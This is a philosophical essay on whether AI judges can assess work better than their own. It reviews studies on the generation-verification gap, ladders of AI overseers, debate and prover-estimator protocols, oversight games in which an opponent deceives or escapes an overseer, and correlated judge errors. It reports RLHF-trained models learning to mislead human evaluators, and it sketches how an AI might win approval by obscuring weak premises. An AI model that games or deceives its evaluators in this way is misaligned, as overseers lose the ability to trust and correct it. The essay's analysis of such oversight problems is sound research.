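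Suppose ten people answer a hard question, and nine of them make the same tempting mistake. Each of the nine will think the other eight are right and the tenth is wrong. To them, the tenth will look no different from someone even more confused than they are.

If this is the normal case, people should be better at recognising work below their own level than work above it, which would count against Adelstein. But the students in the grammar study saw only answers, not the reasons for them. When people see the reasons, as in the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, they often give up a wrong answer for a right one. A philosopher's readers get her argument as well as her conclusion, so they should do better than the nine, at least when they can follow the argument.

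Neither study included judges near the top of a field. Kruger and Dunning quote the psychologist Richard Nisbett's joke about his colleague Amos Tversky, that the quicker you realise Amos is smarter than you, the smarter you must be. The joke implies that recognising people above one's own level gets easier with competence, but there is hardly any data on whether the most competent people find it easier still.

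### Measuring the gap in AI models

Researchers can measure the gap more carefully in AI models, because they can test the same model as author and judge and then repeat the test on a stronger one. They ask a model each question many times and record how often it is right. Then the model scores its own answers, and the researchers keep only those with the highest scores. If the kept answers are right more often than the rest, the model can recognise good answers better than it usually produces them.

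*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compared a model's average answer with the best of several, chosen either by the model's own verdicts or by how severe its criticisms were. On some simple tasks, such as addition, the criticisms worked better than the verdicts. But the comparison wasn't fair, because a human also checked whether the criticisms were valid.

Suppose a weak model and a strong model both select among their own answers:

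| | Accuracy before selecting | Accuracy after selecting | Points gained | Share of the room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 40% | 55% | 15 | 15/60, or a quarter |
| Strong model | 90% | 94% | 4 | 4/10, or two fifths |

Measured in points, the gap has shrunk to about a quarter of its former size. But the strong model got rid of a larger share of its mistakes, so by that measure the gap has grown. Whether the gap narrows as competence rises can depend entirely on how it is measured.

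Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define both. The absolute gap is the number of points gained. The relative gap for a question is

(accuracy after selecting − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before),

which they average over all the questions.

Neither the absolute gap nor the relative gap transfers easily to philosophy. A model that already gets 90% can't gain more than ten points, so its absolute gap may shrink only because the test has a maximum score. Philosophy has no known maximum score. The relative gap avoids this problem, but to calculate it we need to know how far the model is from perfect, and we don't know that for a philosopher.

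Both measures also cover only answers that the model produced itself, so they cannot show whether a model would recognise a right answer that it never finds. Similarly, asking a philosopher to write a hundred drafts and choose the best would test only whether she can recognise her own best work, not good work that she could never have written.

### What happens in larger models

Song and colleagues tested several families of models on school and competition mathematics, with 128 answers to each question. When the models scored their own answers using certain methods, the relative gap rose steadily with the computing used in training. They found no similar trend in the absolute gap. With their strictest selection method, the absolute gaps for four models from one family were 3.1, 7.6, 5.5 and 3.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest.

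These models are old, so the exact figures don't matter much. But they fit the imaginary table well, since the gap widens with competence on one measure and widens and then narrows on the other.

The gap also depended heavily on the task. On trivia questions, the gap was less than one point for every model in one family, even though the largest could answer about 41% of the questions. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so checking adds nothing.

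Song and colleagues expected a large gap on Sudoku, where checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. They used small four-by-four puzzles. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) solved 2% of them and gained nothing by selecting among its answers. A model with 72 billion parameters solved 9%, and selecting raised this by 17 points to about 26%. They suspect that the smaller models lacked the reasoning ability to check a grid at all.

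So the gap can appear as competence rises, even on a task where checking is easy in theory. We should therefore be cautious about inferring anything from beginners in philosophy. If a first-year student can't tell a good paper on free will from a bad one, she may be below the level at which checking starts to work.

Song and colleagues also varied author and judge separately. Larger judges gained more by selecting from the same author's work, while larger authors left the same judge less to gain. In Adelstein's plan both would improve together, so he needs the increase from better judges to keep up with the decrease from better authors.

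### A gap that opens and closes

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models could tell whether a suggested cure was right before they could name the cure themselves. With more training, this gap closed for most of them.

Larger models showed a similar pattern with real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right final score half of the time. When someone suggested a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, an average of 84%. But guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, and the model was only about two thirds of the way from there to perfect accuracy, so the gap between recognising the right score and producing it is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

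The two studies probably disagree because Song and colleagues had models sort their own guesses, while Davidson and colleagues mostly had them judge answers from other sources. A model's own wrong guesses are the ones it rates as plausible, so it should reject them less easily than other wrong answers. If the same is true of people, philosophers will find it easier to judge a stranger's arguments than their own or their students'.

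Davidson and colleagues also found that recognition can lag behind production. When they retrained the models on a new cure for the same disease, the models switched to naming the new cure but still accepted the old one too. The new training had included nothing to show that the old answer was wrong. Similarly, a philosophy student who learns a new theory of knowledge, but never learns what was wrong with the old one, might write only in defence of the new theory and still approve papers that assume the old.

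This study doesn't show, however, that the gap in philosophy will close as AIs improve. The gap on simple facts closes because a model that knows a fact perfectly can both state it and recognise it, and there is no better answer to recognise. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual gaps from gaps in computation, as with factoring, and gaps in aesthetic judgement, as when someone sees that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant but can't write anything like it. They mention earlier work in which AI models preferred stronger models' writing to their own, but point out that nobody can measure the quality of writing objectively. Adelstein's remark about Parfit seems closest to the aesthetic kind of gap.

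### Judging questions one can't answer

If the sceptical view is right, a judge will do badly on questions she couldn't have answered herself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI judges. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions, and the researchers added 40 more on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered all 200, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers.

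The AI judges then saw pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. Krumdick and colleagues measured their agreement with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had answered wrongly.

This suggests that recognition takes the same skill as production, but the figure of 0.16 exaggerates the effect. In this version of the test, GPT-4o compared the other answers with its own, which misleads it when its own answer is wrong. The effect is still real, because its agreement with the experts also fell substantially when it had no answer to compare with.

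The judges did much better when they had a correct answer written by an expert. A small model with the expert's answer could judge better than GPT-4o without it. This fits the third view, that people and models can judge far above their own level if they have an outside check. But the check depends heavily on who supplies it. Fifteen of the forty mathematics and reasoning questions came with reference answers by GPT-4 that were wrong or badly reasoned, until Krumdick and colleagues corrected them.

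Giving the judge an answer key doesn't always help. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that AI judges often fail to follow the key when it conflicts with what they already believe. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a key raised one judge's accuracy from 65% to 92% on questions with a single right answer. But when the judge had to find errors in summaries, which can be good in many different ways, a reference summary seemed to make it mark correct sentences as wrong.

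An examiner who marked essays on free will by comparing them with one excellent essay would probably make the same mistake. She would mark students down for leaving out that essay's arguments, even if they had found better ones.

### Better authors make better mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, varied which model judged, which model answered and how hard the problem was. They used fifteen models and more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each model judged the answers of all the others.

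One judge rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers in mathematics, but only 17% of a much stronger model's. The weak model tended to contradict itself or make other obvious slips. When the stronger model went wrong, it tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the result looked like a good solution. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference isn't simply that strong models fail on harder problems.

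A judge's approval is less useful if she misses a larger share of a strong author's errors than of a weak author's. Suppose that she approves 90% of right answers from either author, but also approves about 32% of the weak author's wrong answers and 85% of the strong author's. If the weak author is right half of the time, about 74% of the answers she approves will be right (0.45 out of 0.61), a gain of 24 points. If the strong author is right 80% of the time, about 81% of the answers she approves will be right (0.72 out of 0.89), a gain of one point.

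Something similar probably happens in philosophy. A weak paper often contains a contradiction that any referee can find, but a paper by a philosopher as good as Lewis is unlikely to contain one. If its conclusion is false, the error is probably in a premise that seems plausible. The problem would be worse with an author who had learned to write whatever judges approve of, but Zhou and colleagues found it even in models that weren't deceptive.

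Zhou and colleagues' experiments give only partial support to the defence that the judge should improve as well. Better problem-solvers were usually better judges, and on problems of medium difficulty the relationship was close to linear. On hard problems it mostly disappeared. Accuracy in judging hard mathematics problems levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%, and in the other subjects better problem-solvers judged hard problems no more accurately than weaker ones.

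One reason is that the judges often worked out their own solution and compared it with the one they were judging, much as Sam did with his grammar test. When they wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, they had made a mistake in their own solution about 39% of the time. These judges were recognising good work partly by producing it, as the sceptical view says judges must. But they could have checked each step in turn or looked for a counterexample, and might then have relied less on their own solutions.

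"Hard" here means hard for this group of models. Current models could probably solve and judge many of these problems easily, so the 65% limit isn't permanent. It may move to harder problems as judges get better. Judges could then keep improving, but there would be no gap between their judging and their solving, because they would still judge badly the problems that were too hard for them to solve.

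### Work without an answer key

A few recent studies use work that is closer to philosophy. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares AI and human marking of Thai bar exam essays. Three human examiners gave one essay 1, 7 and 8 marks, while three AI judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6.

The AI judges agreed with one another much more closely, but that doesn't show they were more accurate. The examiner who gave 1 mark objected that the essay had left out the decisive section of the law. The AI judges noticed the same omission but thought the reasoning was acceptable anyway. So the markers disagreed mostly about how much this flaw mattered, and no answer key could settle that. One essay is weak evidence, but philosophers often have disputes like this. Two referees can agree that a paper ignores an important objection, and one may recommend rejecting the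 paper while the other asks only for a footnote.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that an AI judge's marks on another legal exam, for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, differed substantially from the human examiners' marks. Again, this shows that the AI judge was wrong only if we assume the examiners were right.

Kruger and Dunning had to make such an assumption when they tested people's sense of humour. They asked eight professional comedians to rate thirty jokes and used the ratings as the standard for judging students. They left out one comedian whose ratings had almost no relationship to the others'. This was a sensible way to get a consistent standard. But a philosopher whose opinions bear no relation to her colleagues' may be a crank or may be the only one who is right, and the same procedure would remove her either way.

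Agreement between AI judges is even harder to interpret, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors by one AI judge in a test on medical questions. Three other AI judges gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, compared with about 28% if their errors had been independent. Davidson and colleagues found that models from OpenAI and Google were wrong together about market prices more than twice as often as expected by chance. Sam could rank people better than himself only because their mistakes were independent of his. AI judges often lack that independence, so an AI may approve a stronger AI's bad philosophy because it makes the same mistake.

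### Applying this to philosophy

In the experiments, the gap was absent in the weakest models, appeared at some minimum level of skill, and then grew or shrank depending on the measure, so there is no simple answer to whether it narrows. Adelstein says it would be surprising if the gap abruptly stopped, and nothing here suggests that it does. A gradual decline looks more likely. Judges did worst on problems they couldn't solve, and good authors' mistakes were the hardest to find. Both difficulties would get worse as judges moved on to better work.

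But that prediction relies on another induction, from grammar, sums and Sudoku to philosophy, which is no safer than Adelstein's. Almost all of the experiments test judgements of whether a short answer is correct, which is the task philosophers do worst at, and they provide much less evidence about ranking. Zhou and colleagues claim that their findings should extend to any field in which people can reliably define and check correctness, but in philosophy people mostly can't.

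The only direct evidence about levels of competence in philosophy comes from Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found that the order of the cases affected specialists in ethics no less than other philosophers. If expertise made people better at recognising the right verdict, we would expect a smaller effect among the specialists. However, people with more training might still be better at judging whole arguments.

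Researchers could test this more directly with AI models, since models exist at many levels of competence. They could commission new arguments, have philosophers plant a flaw in half of them, and see how often each model finds the flaw. Gettier's paper wouldn't work for this test, because every current model was trained on the paper and the replies, and would only have to recall that the traditional definition fails. Specialists could then rate arguments written by the same models, without knowing which model wrote which. If stronger models wrote much better arguments but found only slightly more of the flaws, the gap would probably be narrowing for spotting errors. The test would still cover only flaws that a human philosopher had thought of, and a better philosopher's theory may have a flaw that no human has thought of.

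## Can each level of competence judge the next?

An AI slightly better at philosophy than any human might find a flaw that no human has thought of. This is the hope behind a ladder of judges, in which each level of competence assesses and selects the next, slightly higher one. People would have to judge only the first AIs that are a little better than they are, not the best philosophy.

Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, proposes roughly the following:

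1. Human philosophers design tests of philosophical competence and grade AIs on them.
2. Developers modify the AIs to earn better grades, until they are somewhat better at philosophy than most human philosophers.
3. These AIs grade the next generation, which developers modify in the same way.
4. That generation grades its successors, and so on.

The first judgements should be fairly easy. Adelstein places current models below PhD students in philosophy but above most undergraduates, so professional philosophers would start by judging work worse than their own. The gap between recognising good philosophy and producing it matters only once the AIs are as good at philosophy as their judges.

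Adelstein wants judges to grade how well an AI reasons, not whether it agrees with them. Otherwise a utilitarian judge would select utilitarian AIs, which would select more utilitarian AIs, and the process would only produce more articulate defences of the first judge's opinions. He allows that some conclusions, such as that the earth is flat, are so wrong that the reasoning must have failed badly. This exception is sensible but hard to limit. In 1962, a philosopher might have thought that anyone who denied that knowledge is justified true belief had misunderstood the word, but the counterexamples Gettier published the next year convinced most philosophers that the definition was wrong.

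He also suggests training several AIs separately and trusting their conclusions where they agree.

### How far the ladder could reach

The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the first judge can recognise work one unit above its own level. The table shows how much competence the ladder gains if later judges can also recognise work one unit above theirs, or if that distance shrinks.

| Reach of successive judges | Gain after 10 steps | Gain after 100 steps | Limit |
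|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 10 | 100 | none |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … | just under 2 | just under 2 | 2 |

In every row, each judge can recognise work better than its own. But in the last row the ladder's total gain never reaches two units, and in the middle row it takes more than 12,000 steps to gain ten. So Adelstein could be right that the gap never closes, and the ladder could still stall a little above the human level. That might be enough for his more modest claim that AIs will probably get closer to the right answers than people do.

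Judges may also pass on serious mistakes about what good philosophy is. If each step has a 95% chance of avoiding this, and later steps don't correct earlier mistakes, the chance that twenty steps in a row avoid it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For a 90% chance, each step would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

Adelstein expects each round to push the AIs to the limit of what their judges can competently assess, which is presumably where the judges are least reliable. Developers could take smaller steps, but they would need more of them. If steps half as big were 99% reliable, there would be about a 67% chance that all forty were sound. If they were only 97% reliable, the chance would be about 30%, which is worse than before. Halving the size of the steps helps only if it cuts the risk of error at each step by more than about half.

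### Can later judges correct earlier mistakes?

The obvious reply is that later judges would be better philosophers, so they might notice mistakes that earlier judges missed, as philosophers did when they read Gettier.

Repairing earlier mistakes could make a big difference. Suppose whenever the ladder contains a serious mistake, the next judges have a 20% chance of finding and repairing it. The chance that the ladder is sound is then about 80% after twenty steps and stays there after that. If the chance of repair is only 5%, the ladder has about a 56% chance of being sound after twenty steps, and this falls slowly towards 50%.

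But judges can repair a mistake only if they can recognise it, and this is doubtful when the mistake is in the standards that developers used to select them. Suppose human philosophers give slightly too little weight to counterexamples. They will give the best grades to AIs that do the same, and lower grades to an AI that takes counterexamples more seriously, because they will think it fussy. The next generation of AIs will have the same fault, perhaps in a stronger form. This is how a runaway echo chamber forms on one of Nguyen's cognitive islands, except that developers would be building the advisers as well as choosing them. A mistake about a narrower question, such as whether one argument about free will is valid, should be easier to repair because it has less effect on which AIs become judges.

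People would also have to decide whether to believe the correction. If a tenth-generation AI reports that the third generation made a serious mistake, it may have found a real one, or it may have acquired a new fault that makes sound reasoning look mistaken. Both generations may be too far above human philosophers for the philosophers to tell which is true. If people accept the correction, they may have to rebuild every generation since the third.

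Carlsmith's proposal for AI alignment research might help. He wants AIs to do a huge amount of research that people can test by experiment, including research on how to evaluate AIs' work. Developers could then use the improved methods to evaluate work that experiments can't test. In philosophy, they could use the same methods to re-examine earlier steps of the ladder. This would probably catch general faults such as carelessness, but not a fault that affects only ethics.

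### Work written to win approval

A judge's mistakes do more harm when developers train an AI on her opinions. A reader who sometimes admires bad papers ends up with a few on her shelf, but an AI trained to write what she admires will write more of them.

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 papers, 100 of them good. The judge approves 90 of the good papers and 45 of the bad ones. In all 45, unfamiliar terms obscure a weak premise, and she never notices this trick. Developers then train the AI to write papers like the ones she approved, with the same ratio of good to bad, and repeat the process.

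The first round raises the share of good papers from 10% to 67%. But the judge still rejects a tenth of the good papers, and now approves all of the bad ones. Each further round therefore reduces the ratio of good papers to bad by a tenth, and after eight rounds fewer than half of the papers are good. Over those later rounds her approval rate rises from 93% to 95%, so someone who saw only her grades would think the AI was still improving.

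Real training needn't go this way, since developers can stop early or bring in new judges. The outcome may also depend on how carefully the judges read. Fooling a judge who has ten minutes is probably easier than writing good philosophy, but fooling one who has a month and the help of several able critics may be harder.

Some evidence comes from people who had little time to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small AI models on stand-ins for human approval (RLHF is training on human feedback). People then judged answers from before and after the training, with three minutes for a question about a long text and ten for a computer program. On questions that the model got wrong both times, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment and from 47% to 70% in another.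 On programs that it got wrong both times, the share rose from 30% to 48%.

People approved of the models' answers more often after the training, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. People spent at least as long judging them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the answers were correct, the wrong answers misled people far less. Developers can train models this way on programs, but philosophy has no list of correct answers to train on.

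The models are now very old, and current AIs are much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AIs and people try to change strangers' opinions on British political questions. On a 100-point scale, the AIs moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had chosen their issues and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p.

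The listeners were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the speaker had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Speakers who made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

These listeners were members of the public discussing policy, and they weren't grading anyone's reasoning. Philosophers judging an argument would probably be more careful. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI, when limited to human writing speed and length, did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, so a strict word limit might protect a judge. The effect on opinions shrank from about 13 points to 2 over five to ten months. A judge who waited a year before grading might be less easily swayed, but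 developers would find it hard to train an AI on grades that took a year to arrive.

Carlsmith points out that people often have good evidence that a colleague is mostly trying to do good research rather than to please them. Such evidence may be harder to get about an AI trained to earn good grades.

### Debate between AIs

A persuasive author is less dangerous if there is an equally persuasive critic. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs to argue against each other in short statements, with a human judge deciding which gave the most true and useful information. If one AI defended the "no false lemmas" definition of knowledge, the other could win by describing the sheep behind the hedge, so the judge would not have to think of that counterexample herself.

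In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this with models that are now old. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they had not read. The debaters had read it, and each defended one answer. In another setup, the judge questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

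| Judges | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% right | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% right | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became less accurate when their adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when they heard a debate between more persuasive debaters. This suggests that developers can safely train AIs to be persuasive if they also train opponents for them, which is encouraging for the idea that each level of competence can judge the next.

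However, these judges lacked information, not ability. Most of them could have answered the questions if they had read the story. The debaters could also quote from the story, and a program checked whether the quotations were genuine. Two AIs debating free will would have no such text to quote. A philosopher judging them would have all the relevant information but might still not understand the best argument.

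### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate also assumes that the critic can find the flaw in a bad argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem that arose with this assumption when people tried such debates.

Suppose one debater claims that 8,051 is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor other than 1. Her opponent can win by pointing to the range that contains 83. But if the number has 600 digits, a computer may be able to show quickly that it isn't prime without finding any factors. Both debaters then know that one of her claims is false, but neither can tell which. The judge hears one debater give a clear argument and the other insist that there is a mistake somewhere.

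In an ancient paradox, ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. So, after 9,999 removals, a single grain is a heap. Nearly everyone agrees that the conclusion is false, but philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with the argument. If an AI gave an argument whose flaw was equally hard to find, for a conclusion that wasn't obviously false, a critic might know that something was wrong and still lose the debate.

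The judge may not be able to get an argument with every step spelt out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people could judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when a version another AI could judge is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that a human can judge.

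For the heap, the estimator could say that each removal has about a one in 10,000 chance of being the one that leaves no heap. The prover can choose any removal, but she can't show that this estimate is far wrong. The chances add up to about one, so the estimator can reject the conclusion without saying where the argument fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover without using vastly more computing power.

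But the method also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρε, where ρ is a fairly small number. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do. If an argument needs all twenty of its steps, ρ is 20. The arguments in Spinoza's *Ethics* are long chains of such steps, so he would probably do badly as a prover.

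Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of arguments that depend very precisely on many vague judgements. This seems right, and rejecting good work is usually safer than accepting bad work. But if the best philosophy often takes this form, a process in which each level of competence judges the next will be slow to find it.

The proof also assumes that the human judges the final small claim correctly. In ethics, the small claims are often the ones in dispute. Two AIs could reduce a complicated argument about experiments on pigs to whether species matters in itself, and philosophers would still disagree about the answer.

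An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors later found and fixed. This is a good example of people correcting a mistake they or their colleagues had missed, but they had a proof to check.

### How much stronger can the next AI be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how well a ladder of AI overseers would work. They had AIs of different ability play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving or escaping it. In one game, the overseer judges a debate. They then multiplied the chances of success at each step to calculate the chance that the whole ladder would succeed.

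They measured ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points stronger than an opponent should score about ten points out of eleven. When the final AI was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, the best ladder had a 52% chance of success in debate, which is barely better than a judge tossing a coin, and between 9% and 14% in the other games. The chances were generally worse when the final AI was even stronger.

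Adding steps helped in games where overseers gained more from extra ability than their opponents did. A single step generally seemed best where the opponent had the advantage even against an equally able overseer. Debate was one of the more promising games, because stronger judges did better while stronger debaters were no better at fooling them.

A ladder of philosophers could do better than these figures suggest, since researchers had told the opponents in the games to thwart the overseer, and an AI philosopher may be trying to get things right. It could also do worse, because researchers could check the judges of the debates against known answers. Engels and colleagues also calculated the ladders' results without building them, and they warn that the steps may affect one another, which could make errors build up or shrink.

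### Would agreement between AIs show that they were right?

Adelstein's other safeguard is to check whether separately trained AIs reach the same conclusions. He expects them to agree if they are finding the truth. But they would also agree if they made the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar AI models' mistakes are. In its simplest form, their measure is

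(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

It is 0 if two models agree only as often as their accuracy would lead us to expect, and 1 if they always agree. Suppose two AIs each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly:

| Similarity | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
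| 1 | 100% | 80% |

As the AIs make more similar mistakes, they agree more often, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence that they are right. Anyone who saw only the rate of agreement might think the evidence had become stronger.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. If this trend continues, the convergence check will become less useful at higher levels of competence, where people will depend on it most. The tests used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so they don't show how similar today's AIs are when they write philosophy.

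They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. One judge marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from a rival, although the rival had got 51% of the multiple-choice versions right and the smaller model only 41%. This is a problem for Adelstein's rule about grading competence, because a judge could sincerely try to follow it and still favour AIs that think as the judge does.

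In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more when the two made different mistakes. This suggests using a varied group of judges at each step. Developers could also compare the ladder's conclusions with those of AIs selected in another way, as in Shulman's proposal. Adelstein himself suggests using several methods and trusting them where they agree. Agreement between very different methods would be better evidence than agreement between similar AIs, though the AIs might still have learned from the same books.

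The check is more reliable when the AIs disagree. If one ladder produces a brilliant Kantian and another an equally brilliant utilitarian, they can't both have the whole truth about ethics. Developers would then know not to hand decisions to either on the assumption that a good enough philosopher must be right.
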